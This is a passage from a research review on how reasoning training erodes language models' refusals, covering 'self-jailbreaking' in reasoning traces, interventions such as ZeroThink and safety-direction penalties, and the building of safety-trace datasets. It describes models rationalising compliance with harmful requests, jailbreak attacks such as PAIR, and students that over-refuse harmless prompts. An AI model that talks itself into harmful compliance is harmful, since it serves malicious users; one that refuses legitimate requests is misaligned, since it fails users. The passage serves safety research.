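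If reasoning training weakens refusals only by making a model forget them, it should have little effect on the safety of a model that never learned to refuse. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough check using OLMo 3, a family of open models with published checkpoints from each training stage. The pretrained model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of one set of harmful requests and 35.4% of another. A version trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning gave unsafe answers to 35.1% and 39.2%. These results fit the forgetting account, although reinforcement learning may affect a model differently from distillation.

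### Reasoning towards compliance

Yong and Bach describe a different failure, which they call self-jailbreaking. A reasoning model argues itself out of its safety training and helps with a malicious request, although the user hasn't tried to trick it. Typically, the model notes in its trace that the request is illegal, then assumes that the user is a security professional or a student, or that the question is hypothetical, and starts planning an answer. Nothing in the prompt supports these assumptions. The phrases that the model s1.1 commonly uses to introduce them don't appear in its thousand training examples, so it didn't simply copy them.

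To measure how often self-jailbreaking happens, Yong and Bach had GPT-5 examine each trace sentence by sentence. They checked its labels against 250 traces they had annotated by hand, containing nearly 8,300 sentences. Of the traces GPT-5 flagged, 93.9% did contain self-jailbreaking, and it found 93.0% of all the traces that did.

Depending on the model, between 20% and 60% of unsafe answers followed a trace with at least one self-jailbreaking sentence, so the rest need another explanation. The share caused by self-jailbreaking could be even lower, because a model may write such a sentence when it would have complied anyway. Yong and Bach also fixed the length of the traces at 500 tokens, far shorter than many reasoning traces, which may have cut off some passages where the model would have reconsidered.

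#### Recognising harm without refusing

When Yong and Bach asked the same models directly whether StrongREJECT prompts were safe or unsafe, the models answered "unsafe" 95% to 99% of the time. This suggests that the models could still identify harmful requests. But every prompt in the test was harmful, so a model that labelled everything unsafe would have scored 100%.

In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen's 3B and 7B instruct models on 10,000 distilled reasoning examples. They trained simple classifiers on the models' activations at the end of each prompt. One classifier separated harmful prompts from harmless ones with about 98% accuracy before and after the reasoning training. Another predicted whether the model would refuse, and it did better than always guessing the more common outcome before the training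 but not afterwards.

So the models still represented the harm, but their activations at the end of the prompt no longer predicted whether they would refuse. One would expect this if refusal now depended on the reasoning trace. The result doesn't rule out every kind of forgetting, because a model could still represent harm but lose its tendency to refuse.

#### Changes inside the model

Yong and Bach looked for that habit in the activations of s1.1-7B and its source model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They had the source model respond to 100 safety-related questions under opposing instructions, either always to help or always to decline. The average difference in activations between the two gave them a compliance direction. They found a direction for perceived harmfulness in a similar way, with instructions to label every request harmful or every request safe. They could then score any point in a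 trace:

$$\text{score}_\ell=\frac{\langle h_\ell, v_\ell\rangle}{\lVert V\rVert}$$

Here h_ℓ is the model's activations at layer ℓ, v_ℓ is the direction at that layer, and V is the directions of all layers joined into one vector. A positive score means the activations point along the direction.

At the end of a harmful prompt, before either model had begun its trace, the source model's compliance score was strongly negative and s1.1-7B's was strongly positive. Reasoning training had therefore already made s1.1-7B more compliant, and excuses in the trace can't explain that part of the change.

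To isolate the effect of the excuses, they ran a further experiment on 102 cases they had annotated by hand. They stopped the model after a self-jailbreaking sentence and had it rewrite that sentence until GPT-5 no longer flagged it. Everything before the sentence stayed the same.

| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Original self-jailbreaking sentence | +3.1 ± 0.8 | −2.9 ± 0.4 |
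| Rewritten sentence | −0.2 ± 0.7 | +0.1 ± 0.5 |

This is good evidence that the excuses themselves change the model's internal state. The table doesn't show whether the final answers changed, but a related experiment does. After a self-jailbreaking sentence, s1.1-7B normally gave at least an outline of how to carry out the request about 90% of the time. When Yong and Bach added the perceived-harmfulness direction back into its activations at that point, it refused more often, and stronger additions produced more refusals.

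The absolute level of perceived harmfulness is harder to interpret, because before the trace began it was "safe" or "harmful" depending on the tokens used to find the direction. In the trace examined with both sets of tokens, the level fell at the self-jailbreaking sentences each time.

A student's compliance can also be decided before its trace contains any excuse. Yamaguchi and colleagues studied prompts that DeepSeek's 8B student sometimes refused and sometimes answered, and found that the first sentence of the trace often determined the outcome. For one prompt, they fixed the opening sentence and sampled 15 continuations. One opening led to a refusal every time, while another with nearly the same meaning led to almost full compliance. The same openings had broadly similar effects on DeepSeek's 7B student, so both students may have learned these associations from their shared teacher.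 Training a student only to reject excuses would come too late in such cases.

Safety traces seem to make a model refuse despite its excuses for complying, rather than remove those excuses. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B with a small number of safety traces, and it refused most harmful requests, but about 37% of its safe responses still contained self-jailbreaking. Its compliance score had fallen, so the excuses no longer led to a harmful answer. Some of this self-jailbreaking may not be a problem, because a safety trace is supposed to show the model weighing an innocent reading and rejecting it. In their published example, the model considers offering general information about a computer virus, notes that the user asked for instructions, and refuses.

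### Switching the reasoning off

If the trace leads students to comply, removing it should make them safer. Jiang and colleagues tested this on all six R1-distilled models without retraining them. In ZeroThink, they started each response with an empty pair of thinking tags, so the model had to answer immediately. In LessThink, they filled the tags with one short sentence saying that the request needed little thought. In MoreThink, they lengthened the trace by making the model continue whenever it was about to end its trace, up to 10 times or until it had written 10,000 tokens. The table gives safety rates on the full StrongREJECT set.

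| Student | Normal | ZeroThink | LessThink | MoreThink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 19.2% | 95.2% | 71.2% | 31.0% |
| 7B | 36.4% | 99.7% | 94.2% | 42.2% |
| 8B | 46.6% | 99.7% | 98.1% | 61.3% |
| 14B | 42.8% | 99.7% | 99.4% | 73.2% |
| 32B | 50.5% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 76.4% |
| 70B | 55.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 86.9% |

Part of the improvement from ZeroThink comes from the scoring, because Jiang and colleagues judged the trace and answer together, and an empty trace can't contain anything harmful. But in normal use, 36.5% of the answers were unsafe when judged alone, while under ZeroThink no student gave unsafe responses more than 5% of the time. Most of the improvement must therefore come from safer answers. ZeroThink also helped with jailbreak prompts, raising the 7B student's safety rate from 49.6% to 89.2%.

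Yong and Bach argue that the model jailbreaks itself in its reasoning trace, so it cannot do so without one. The result is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of forgetting, in which the student has lost the ability to refuse, because such a student should comply whether or not it reasons first. The result still fits a weaker version, in which the student can refuse at the start of an answer but has no habit of refusing after a long trace. Reasoning data would encourage this, because nearly every trace in it ends in a solution.

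The 99.7% is also hard to explain because the 7B student's source model was a pretrained mathematics model, and it is unclear where the student learned to refuse. One guess is that any refusals in DeepSeek's general training examples came after little or no reasoning, so an empty trace would resemble the examples where the student had seen refusals.

The gains from MoreThink are harder to explain with either account. If a student had forgotten how to refuse, extra thinking shouldn't help, and if traces produce excuses, longer ones should contain more of them. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a longer trace gives the model a chance to reflect on what it has written. This fits the evidence that students still recognise harm, as well as the larger gains in bigger models, which may be better at correcting themselves. On jailbreak prompts, however, MoreThink added only a few points for most students.

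#### The same weights with and without a trace

Qwen3 models can respond with or without a trace, so researchers can study the effect of reasoning without changing the weights. Latif and colleagues judged only the final answers of four small Qwen3 models and found that reasoning raised the share of unsafe answers by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points, though the smallest rise, in the 8B model, was not statistically significant. Yan and colleagues found rises of 6 to 15.5 points in four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Forgetting can't explain a difference between two modes of the same model, so the trace must contribute to it. However, the effect is much smaller than in the R1-distilled models, and Li and colleagues found the opposite effect in GLM-4.5-Air. The content a model has learned to write in its trace therefore appears to matter more than the presence of a trace.

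Yan and colleagues also found a possible mechanism in Qwen3-4B. With reasoning switched off, some attention heads (the components that draw information from earlier tokens) focused on the empty space between the thinking tags. Activations there distinguished requests the model would refuse from those it would answer, and disabling these heads weakened the refusal signal more than disabling random ones. When the model reasoned, the signals for refusing and complying overlapped within the trace. The empty space may therefore act as a cue to refuse, at least in a model that has a no-reasoning mode.

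None of these settings is a satisfactory fix. ZeroThink removes the reasoning the student was trained to do, and LessThink removes nearly all of it. Applying them only to harmful prompts would require a classifier to identify those prompts. MoreThink can add thousands of tokens to every response, and the 7B student was still unsafe more than half the time with it.

### Penalising movement along a safety direction

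Zhu and colleagues tried to prevent the damage during reasoning training, without any safety traces. They took 520 harmful prompts, paired each with a refusal and with a compliant reply, and used the average difference in activations as a safety direction. They also found a direction that separated correct from incorrect reasoning. In the middle and later layers, it pointed slightly against the safety direction, which suggests that better reasoning comes at a small cost to safety. Their method adds a penalty to the usual loss:

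$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}+\gamma\,\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{\ell\in M} d_\ell^{\,2},\qquad d_\ell=(h_\ell^{\text{student}}-h_\ell^{\text{source}})\cdot \hat S_\ell$$

L_CE is the ordinary distillation loss. For each layer ℓ in a chosen set M, d_ℓ measures how far training has moved the student's activations from the source model's along the safety direction Ŝ_ℓ. The weight γ sets the strength of the penalty on this movement. The penalty does not directly restrict movement in other directions, so in principle the student can still learn to reason.

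As a control for the training data, fine-tuning the 3B model on 10,000 mathematics solutions without thinking tags raised its rate of harmful answers from 10.0% to 12.7%. Fine-tuning on distilled traces raised it to 20.3%. The subject matter alone therefore did little damage. But the control data differed from the distilled traces in both corpus and tags, and training on it didn't improve the model's reasoning, so the comparison can't establish that the tags caused the larger increase.

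After training on distilled traces, the 14B model almost never wrote a trace of its own, and it did not become less safe. Harmful answers also did not increase in two small models from other families, Gemma and Ministral, although the training made their reasoning worse. Only the 3B and 7B Qwen models became less safe while keeping their reasoning performance, and Zhu and colleagues tested the penalty on these two.

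| | 3B source | 3B trained | 3B with penalty | 7B source | 7B trained | 7B with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 10.0% | 20.3% | 10.0% | 13.3% | 25.3% | 11.3% |
| Responses with a trace | 0% | 46% | 100% | 0% | 60% | 18% |
| Harmful answers among those with a trace | – | 42% | 10% | – | 39% | 42% |
| GPQA accuracy | 29.7% | 28.6% | 25.9% | 33.3% | 35.7% | 31.3% |

The other rows show that the repair is incomplete, although it looks complete in the first. The 7B model became safer because the penalty taught it to stop writing traces for most harmful prompts, in effect applying ZeroThink to itself. When it did write a trace, it was as likely as before to give a harmful answer.

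The 3B model kept reasoning, but many of its refusals were poor. Of its 300 responses to harmful prompts, 181 were repetitive loops that either ended in a refusal or ran out of space. Zhu and colleagues counted all of these as refusals, including 56 that contained some harmful material.

Both models also scored lower on GPQA than before the reasoning training, although the differences were within the margin of error. The 3B model's rate of harmful answers varied between 7.7% and 18.0% as the penalty's weight changed, with no steady pattern.

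The penalty keeps the student close to its source model, but that model never produced reasoning traces, so the student can't learn from it how a trace ends in a refusal. Safety traces give the student examples of this.

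## Building a set of safety traces

Building safety traces takes the same steps as any reasoning distillation, but builders have to choose which prompts to use, how to guide the teacher, what to filter out and how to balance the rest. Three datasets from early 2025 show how much these choices matter. Jiang and colleagues built SafeChain, which has 40,000 examples. *RealSafe-R1* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 15,000, and Wang and colleagues cut STAR-1 to exactly 1,000. Later that year, for *UnsafeChain*, Tomar, Nakov and Wang (2025) sought prompts that the earlier builders' filters tended to remove.

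| | SafeChain | RealSafe-R1 | STAR-1 | UnsafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompts | 50,000 from WildJailbreak, half of them harmless | Harmful requests from two datasets | 529,816 requests from 18 datasets | Harmful and ordinary prompts from six datasets |
| Writer of the traces | DeepSeek's 70B student | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4.1 |
| Guidance to the writer | None described | Short instruction to notice risks and refuse | Written policy for the type of request | Request for a safe, reasoned response |
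| Filter | Llama Guard passes all five responses | Answer refuses explicitly | GPT-4o gives full marks on three criteria | Llama Guard passes the new response |
| Final size | 40,000 | 15,000 | 1,000 | 13,604 |

### Collecting the prompts

SafeChain draws only on WildJailbreak, which contains plain harmful requests, harmful jailbreak prompts, plain harmless requests, and harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. Jiang and colleagues took 12,500 of each. Their filter then removed more harmful prompts than harmless ones, so harmless prompts make up 55% of the finished dataset. According to the published category counts, fewer than 18,000 of the 40,000 examples are responses to harmful prompts, although Tomar and colleagues describe SafeChain as consisting only of harmful instructions.

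Zhang, Zeng and colleagues used only harmful prompts. They combined requests labelled unsafe in PKU-SafeRLHF, a large set of questions and answers with safety labels, with jailbreak prompts from the JailbreakV-28k collection. They wanted requests with a plainly unacceptable purpose, so that refusing would always be right. This simplifies the rest of the work, but a harmless prompt mislabelled as harmful enters the training data with a refusal attached. The line between the two isn't always obvious. One of the paper's jailbreak examples asks for help coding a social media bot that takes controversial positions for a debate class.

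Wang and colleagues went for breadth. People wrote some of their 529,816 requests, language models wrote others, and some came from templates. WildJailbreak and BeaverTails supply about 84% of the pool, which contained many near-copies. The researchers removed these with three tests:

1. Shared wording: they dropped prompts that had a short run of words in common with another prompt. The run was between five and eight words long, depending on the size and quality of the source.
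2. Similar vocabulary: they compared the words in each pair of prompts, giving rare words more weight, and dropped prompts with a similarity above 0.6.
3. Similar meaning: a small language model turned each prompt into a vector, and they dropped prompts whose vectors had a similarity above 0.7.

This left 40,961 prompts, about one in thirteen. GPT-4o then sorted them into eight categories, such as privacy, self-harm and intellectual property, and Wang and colleagues set aside any that fitted none. The leftovers included harmless prompts kept by mistake and borderline ones, such as political controversies that countries treat differently. Leaving these out keeps the labels clean, but the student model gets no training in difficult judgements.

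Tomar and colleagues selected prompts by running them through DeepSeek's 8B student and using Llama Guard to pick out those that drew an unsafe response. They argue that a strong model can learn the format of safety reasoning from easy prompts and apply it to hard ones unaided, while a weak model has to be trained on the hard ones. Of the 13,604 prompts, 10,000 come from WildJailbreak. The others come from StrongREJECT and from sets of mathematics, coding, factual and general questions. Only 126 of the 213 StrongREJECT prompts in the training set had drawn an unsafe response, so the prompts are not all hard, although the paper describes them that way.

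### Writing the traces

The simplest way to get traces is to give the teacher the bare prompts. For SafeChain, Jiang and colleagues sampled five responses to each prompt from DeepSeek's 70B R1-distilled model, and they don't mention instructing it to be careful. This teacher has the same safety weakness as the students it was meant to repair, so SafeChain depends heavily on its filter.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues used the full DeepSeek-R1 and first examined how it handles risky requests. In one example, a user asks how to hold a large event without alerting law enforcement. The trace mentions that the event may be a protest, that the user may fear political repression and that the plan may be illegal. The answer then recommends using encrypted messaging and avoiding public promotion. The researchers concluded that R1 can recognise a risk but has no clear way of responding to it.

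The researchers first tried giving R1 written safety policies, as OpenAI does in deliberative alignment. R1 sometimes used the policies to justify complying with an unsafe request, by placing it in a category with laxer rules. The researchers then replaced the policies with a short instruction to answer as well as possible while watching for illegal or unethical purposes. If there is a very apparent risk, R1 should identify it in its trace and refuse clearly, using words such as "sorry" or "cannot assist with". Otherwise, it should do what the user wants. Because every prompt was harmful and the researchers kept only refusals, the student is never trained on an example of that last case.

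Wang and colleagues kept the policies, with one for each of their eight categories. Each policy states an objective and a few rules. Under the policy on violence, for instance, the model must refuse to help plan an attack or build a weapon, may give historical or factual information, and should avoid glorifying violence. R1 receives only the policies for the categories that GPT-4o assigned to the request, so it has less room to choose a more lenient one.

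The prompt instructs R1 to cite the relevant parts of the policy and to decide between refusing, giving a safe version of the answer and complying. It also instructs R1 to treat the policies as its memory, not as user input. Otherwise a trace might refer to a user-supplied document that the student never sees. Neither group tried the other's method on its own prompts, so it is hard to say how often R1's evasions would have spoiled STAR-1's traces before filtering.

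For UnsafeChain, GPT-4.1 wrote a new response to each prompt, and the student trains only on these new responses. Tomar and colleagues say that this teaches the student to recover from unsafe output. But the instruction they print includes only the user's prompt, not the original unsafe response, and asks for safe, factual and logical reasoning followed by an answer. Nothing in this procedure makes a trace start to go wrong and then correct itself. In effect, UnsafeChain is a set of ordinary safety traces on unusually hard prompts.

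GPT-4.1 is also not a reasoning model. Tomar and colleagues chose it partly because OpenAI hides its reasoning models' traces, so their student model learns from text that a chat model wrote in the style of a trace.

A builder can also generate safety traces without a separate teacher. *ThinkSafe* (2026) describes instructing a frozen copy of the student to refuse, collecting the traces it writes, and training the student on those that pass a guard model's check. These traces should be closer than a teacher's to what the student normally writes, so training on them should disturb its other abilities less. The method assumes that the student still has some knowledge of safety from earlier training. According to *ThinkSafe*, this may not hold for models without safety training. Five of the six R1-distilled students started from such models.

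### Filtering the responses

Jiang and colleagues kept a prompt only if Llama Guard passed all five of the teacher's responses, and then drew one of the five at random. If each response to a prompt passes independently with probability p, the chance of keeping the prompt is

$$P(\text{keep}) = p^5$$

A prompt that the teacher handles safely 99% of the time has a 95% chance of being kept. At 90% the chance falls to 59%, and at 50% to 3%. The rule is good at keeping out unsafe responses, because an unsafe response that Llama Guard misses can enter only if the other four responses also pass. But it also favours prompts that the teacher already handled reliably, as the counts for the four kinds of prompt show.

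| Kind of prompt | Sampled | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, plain | 12,500 | 11,056 | 88% |
| Harmless, in the style of a jailbreak | 12,500 | 11,056 | 88% |
| Harmful, plain | 12,500 | 8,591 | 69% |
| Harmful, in the style of a jailbreak | 12,500 | 9,297 | 74% |

The researchers also seem to have trimmed the set, since the two harmless groups have identical counts and the total is a round 40,000. The true pass rates may therefore be a little higher. The filter still probably removed thousands of harmful prompts. The teacher will have complied at least once on many of them, and a student most needs good examples for those prompts.

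*Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of loss. The researchers had Qwen3-8B write its own refusals to about 40,000 prompts asking for political manipulation, and checked each refusal with a guard model. After one attempt per prompt, 8,009 prompts (19.88%) had no acceptable refusal. The usual practice would be to drop these prompts without comment. Retrying them with progressively firmer instructions to refuse left only 79 prompts (0.20%) without an acceptable refusal.

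Retrying takes little effort, and builders who skip it should at least report how many prompts they lost. It is less clear whether the recovered prompts make a better student. López-Ávila and colleagues don't claim they do, and a student trained on the fuller set refused 74% of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from 2%.

Filtering was easier for Zhang, Zeng and colleagues because the correct response to every prompt was a refusal. They removed any response that did not refuse explicitly, and the stock phrases in their instruction make refusals easy to detect. Because they checked only the outcome, a trace that discusses harmful details before refusing can pass the filter.

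STAR-1's filter examines the trace as well. GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 10 on three criteria:

- Safety: the trace and the answer are both helpful, honest and harmless.
- Relevance: the trace applies only the policy rules that fit the request, and uses their content instead of just naming the policy.
- Reasoning: the trace is logical and consistent with the answer.

Wang and colleagues kept only responses that scored 10 on all three, which left 2,368, or about 6%. To test whether this filtering helped, they also trained students on 1,000 examples with an average score of 7.7. The table gives the average safety rate over StrongREJECT, JailbreakBench, WildJailbreak and WildChat. WildChat is a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models, from which they took 370 highly toxic prompts.

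| Training data | 1.5B student | 7B student |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 35.8% | 45.4% |
| 1,000 random SafeChain examples | 66.1% | 67.1% |
| 1,000 examples with medium scores | 76.0% | 83.9% |
| 1,000 examples with perfect scores (STAR-1) | 90.3% | 93.3% |

The perfect-score examples produced safety rates 14.3 and 9.4 points higher than the medium ones, and chance is very unlikely to explain differences this large on about a thousand prompts. The cause is less clear, because a response can lose marks for being slightly unsafe, citing the wrong rule or reasoning loosely, and the experiment doesn't separate these faults. The two sets also contain different prompts, and those that led to poor traces may differ in other ways from those that led to perfect ones. A high score also doesn't guarantee a good trace, since even heavily filtered sets contain flawed ones.

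The medium examples also did better than SafeChain's, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the policy citations. They may be right, but SafeChain also had a less safe teacher, and in a random sample of 1,000 of its examples, only about 450 respond to harmful prompts.

### Balancing the set

Even a set of excellent responses can be lopsided. If most of the perfect scores came from one source and one type of harm, the student would see little else. Wang and colleagues reduced their 2,368 examples to 1,000 by repeatedly removing one from a crowded group. For each example, they calculated what they call a discard probability, w, from two shares:

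$$u=\frac{n_s}{N},\qquad v=\frac{n_c}{N}$$

$$w=\begin{cases}u\,v & \text{if } u\ge\bar u \text{ and } v\ge\bar v\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here N is the number of examples remaining, n_s is how many of them share the example's source, and n_c is how many share its safety category. The paper doesn't define the two barred terms, but they seem to be the average shares of a source and of a category. Despite its name, the discard probability is used as a ranking score. The procedure removes the example with the highest value, recalculates the shares and repeats.

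Suppose that 100 examples remain, spread over four sources and four categories, so the average share is 25% in both cases.

| Source | Examples | Category | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | Fraud | 40 |
| B | 30 | Violence | 30 |
| C | 15 | Privacy | 20 |
| D | 5 | Self-harm | 10 |

A fraud example from source A has a value of 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20. A violence example from A has a value of 0.15, and a fraud example from B has a value of 0.12. A fraud example from C and a privacy example from A both get 0, because source C and the privacy category have below-average shares. The procedure therefore removes a fraud example from A. With 99 examples left, the other fraud examples from A each have a value of (49/99) × (39/99), or about 0.195. This is still the highest value, so the procedure removes another of them. After ten removals, fraud and violence have 30 examples each, and the procedure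 starts removing violence examples from A as well.

The rule protects small groups, since an example from a rare source stays in even if its category is crowded. But it can't add examples, so a category that produced few perfect scores remains small. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that STAR-1 is more even than the original pool but not uniform. It is also hard to say how much the balancing contributed to the results without a comparison with 1,000 perfect-score examples chosen at random.

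### How much safer the students became

Jiang and colleagues trained DeepSeek's 7B and 8B students on SafeChain for two epochs. For comparison, they trained the same students on the same 40,000 prompts paired with safe GPT-3.5 responses, which contain no long reasoning traces.

| Student | Training data | StrongREJECT safety rate | WildJailbreak safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 36.4% | 49.6% |
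| 7B | SafeChain | 53.4% | 61.2% |
| 7B | GPT-3.5 answers | 95.2% | 96.8% |
| 8B | None | 46.6% | 48.8% |
| 8B | SafeChain | 62.3% | 62.8% |
| 8B | GPT-3.5 answers | 98.1% | 97.2% |

Training on the short answers made the students far safer but badly damaged their programming ability. Jiang and colleagues attribute the safety gain to GPT-3.5's strict moderation. The scoring may also have contributed, as it did with ZeroThink, because a student that answers without a trace has no trace that could be judged unsafe.

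SafeChain's modest results make more sense when compared with its teacher's. The 70B distilled model that wrote the traces responded safely to 55.3% of StrongREJECT requests and 67.2% of WildJailbreak prompts, and both trained students scored within about seven points of it on each test. This could be a coincidence, but students would be expected to score roughly the same as a teacher they imitate if it was not instructed to be safer than usual.

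RealSafe-R1's teacher did have such an instruction, and the effect was much larger. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues trained five students for a single pass and tested them on the original requests and two attacks, using StrongREJECT's own scorer, on which lower is safer. In PAIR, a second language model keeps rewriting the request to get past the refusal. The other attack uses misrepresentation to make the request more persuasive.

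| Student | Direct requests | PAIR attack | Persuasion attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.62 → 0.00 | 0.48 → 0.02 | 0.59 → 0.01 |
| 7B | 0.44 → 0.00 | 0.61 → 0.11 | 0.58 → 0.02 |
| 8B | 0.36 → 0.00 | 0.71 → 0.25 | 0.63 → 0.01 |
| 14B | 0.30 → 0.00 | 0.72 → 0.15 | 0.59 → 0.07 |
| 32B | 0.25 → 0.00 | 0.73 → 0.27 | 0.61 → 0.10 |

An 8B student trained on SafeChain scored 0.19, 0.68 and 0.50 on the same three tests, so it remained almost as vulnerable to PAIR as an untrained one. The 5,000 jailbreak prompts in RealSafe-R1's data probably help, but SafeChain has over 9,000, so the number of such prompts can't fully explain the difference. The RealSafe-R1 students were weakest on messages from real users. The 32B student still fully answered 31.8% of the harmful WildChat prompts, down from 49.8% before training. Some students also became safe by refusing almost everything. The 7B student fully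 refused 98.0% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, but it also refused 88.8% of the harmless ones.

STAR-1 raised the safety rate by 40 points on average. Wang and colleagues trained five students for five passes over the 1,000 examples. Training the 8B student took 45 minutes on eight graphics cards. The rates below are averages over the same four tests as before, and the last column is calculated from them.

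| Student | Before | After | Gain in points | Share of unsafe responses eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 35.8% | 90.3% | 54.5 | 85% |
| 7B | 45.4% | 93.3% | 47.9 | 88% |
| 8B | 55.7% | 94.6% | 38.9 | 88% |
| 14B | 64.5% | 95.6% | 31.1 | 88% |
| 32B | 68.4% | 96.1% | 27.7 | 88% |

The training eliminated between 85% and 88% of unsafe responses at every model size. Wang and colleagues describe the shrinking absolute gains as a diminishing return, because larger models are safer to begin with.

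A thousand examples therefore did more than SafeChain's 40,000, although the two datasets differ in much more than size.

### Whether hard prompts help

In UnsafeChain, the safety rate on WildJailbreak rose from 38.4% to 64.8% for the 1.5B student, from 60.8% to 74.8% for the 7B and from 64.8% to 77.2% for the 8B. Tomar and colleagues also report large gains on StrongREJECT, but the scores before and after training are comparable only for the smallest student, which went from 9% to 48%. The two larger students' percentages before training are only possible with the full set of 313 prompts, while their percentages after training are consistent with the 100 prompts held out for testing.

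JailbreakBench is a better test of whether the training generalizes to new prompts, because UnsafeChain contains none of its prompts. The 7B student's score barely changed on JailbreakBench (52.0% to 52.3%), and the 8B student's rose from 53.0% to 59.7%.

Comparing two 1,000-example subsets of UnsafeChain helps isolate the effect of hard prompts. Tomar and colleagues sampled one at random and filled the other with prompts that had led to a bad response.

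| Student | Subset | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Random | 37.2% | 7% | 44.3% |
| 1.5B | Hard | 35.2% | 9% | 47.7% |
| 7B | Random | 61.6% | 26% | 52.7% |
| 7B | Hard | 62.0% | 30% | 51.3% |
| 8B | Random | 65.6% | 35% | 56.0% |
| 8B | Hard | 73.6% | 44% | 59.7% |

Hard prompts helped the 8B student on all three tests but made little difference to the two smaller students. This contradicts the prediction that weaker models need them most, possibly because the researchers chose the prompts based on the 8B student's failures, and a prompt that is hard for one model may not be especially hard for another. Anyone trying this approach should probably collect failures from the student they plan to train.

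Tomar and colleagues also report that the hard subset beat STAR-1 in 21 of 36 comparisons, with 14 losses and a tie. The comparisons include mathematics and coding tests, and chance alone would often produce a margin almost as large. The set-up also gave STAR-1 little chance to work. Tomar and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, and they limited responses to about a thousand tokens or fewer. Under these conditions, the 7B student had a StrongREJECT safety rate of 31% after training on STAR-1, whereas Wang and colleagues had measured 99%.

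SafeChain's results varied just as much. In the same set-up, training on it lowered the 7B student's StrongREJECT safety rate from 31.9% to 26.5%, whereas Wang and colleagues reported a rise from 36.1% to 64.9%. The drop is 17 prompts out of 313 and may be noise, but the large gain clearly did not appear. The safety rate reported in a dataset's paper is therefore a poor predictor of the rate others will get with a different training method.

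### When the filter is also the judge

Jiang and colleagues used Llama Guard both to select SafeChain's responses and to grade the students, so the grading won't reveal mistakes that Llama Guard makes consistently. For example, if it never flags a certain kind of harmful response, such responses enter the training data, the student learns to write them, and the test counts them as safe. Tomar and colleagues filtered with one version of Llama Guard and graded with a later one, which helps only to the extent that the two versions make different mistakes. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by filtering with GPT-4o and grading with Llama Guard.

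López-Ávila and colleagues point out one such gap. The election category in Llama Guard 3 covers only false information about electoral systems and processes, so a response that supplies targeted political propaganda could pass both the filter and the test. *ThinkSafe* also lists its guard model as a limit on the quality of its data.

Results from a different grader give some idea of how much this affected SafeChain. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues tested the 8B student trained on it and found that its harmfulness, as measured by StrongREJECT's own scorer, fell from 0.36 to 0.19. But the student fully refused only 25.0% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, compared with 24.5% before training. A model can respond safely without refusing, so the two results are compatible, and they suggest that SafeChain mostly taught the student to give milder answers.

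### Overlap between training and test prompts

A student may do well on a test because it was trained on similar prompts. SafeChain takes all its prompts from WildJailbreak, which is also one of its two tests, and Jiang and colleagues don't describe a check for duplicates. The overlap doesn't seem to have inflated their results much, because the gains on WildJailbreak (11.6 and 14.0 points) were smaller than those on StrongREJECT (17.0 and 15.7 points), which supplied no training prompts. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues don't mention such a check either. UnsafeChain divides StrongREJECT between training and testing, so the two sets contain very similar requests.

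STAR-1 has the best protection against overlap with the test prompts. Wang and colleagues ran all three of their duplicate tests against those prompts as well, and removed any training prompt that came too close. This catches copies and paraphrases but not a shared style. Their trained 32B student has an average safety rate 8.1 points above the instruct model's, and about three quarters of this lead comes from the WildJailbreak test prompts. WildJailbreak was also the largest source in their original pool, while the instruct model, as far as anyone knows, was not specially trained for that style of jailbreak. A fairer test would use attacks from a source that contributed nothing to the training data.

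### Blind spots in the teacher

A filter can remove the teacher's bad responses, but it can't add good ones that the teacher never writes. If DeepSeek-R1 regularly misses the danger in some type of request, a good filter will delete its responses and the student will have no examples of that type. A filter that misses the same danger will keep the responses, and the student will learn to comply. Using a filter from a different developer makes this less likely, but supplying the missing examples still requires retries, a different teacher or writing them by hand.

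Builders can find such gaps by counting the discarded prompts in each category and reading samples of both these and the examples they kept. Tomar and colleagues acknowledge that no human expert verified GPT-4.1's responses, and warn that some may look safe but be unethical or factually wrong. Reading all 13,604 would take weeks, but a few hundred would be enough to reveal a common fault.

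## What the trace should say and how long it should be

The datasets in the previous section differ in prompts, teachers, filters and sizes, so we can't tell from their results which way of writing a trace works best. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2026) came much closer to a fair comparison in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*. They used six methods to produce responses to the same pool of harmful prompts, trained the same four models on each set of responses, and gave every trained model the same tests.

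The pool has 4,000 prompts, made by combining 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench collection with 20 hand-written jailbreak templates. For each kind of response, the researchers removed any that failed ReasoningShield, a guard model that checks both the trace and the answer, and drew 1,000 examples from the rest. The six sets therefore don't contain exactly the same 1,000 prompts. The researchers then added the same 100 harmless examples to each set.

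| Kind of response | Writer | Guidance | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | DeepSeek-R1 | None | 566 |
| RealSafe | DeepSeek-R1 | RealSafe-R1's short instruction to notice risks and refuse | 435 |
| Improved | DeepSeek-R1 | A stricter instruction, described below | 397 |
| Short | GPT-4o | Consider the request's safety in a short, precise trace | 155 |
| Template | GPT-4o | Check the request against eight fixed categories of harm | 176 |
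| Empty | Fixed text | Nothing between the thinking tags, then a one-sentence refusal | 17 |

The safety tests used 50 requests from AdvBench, first as written, then reworded by a persuasion attack, and then with the PAIR attack. Llama Guard judged the responses.

### Why safe responses from DeepSeek-R1 helped so little

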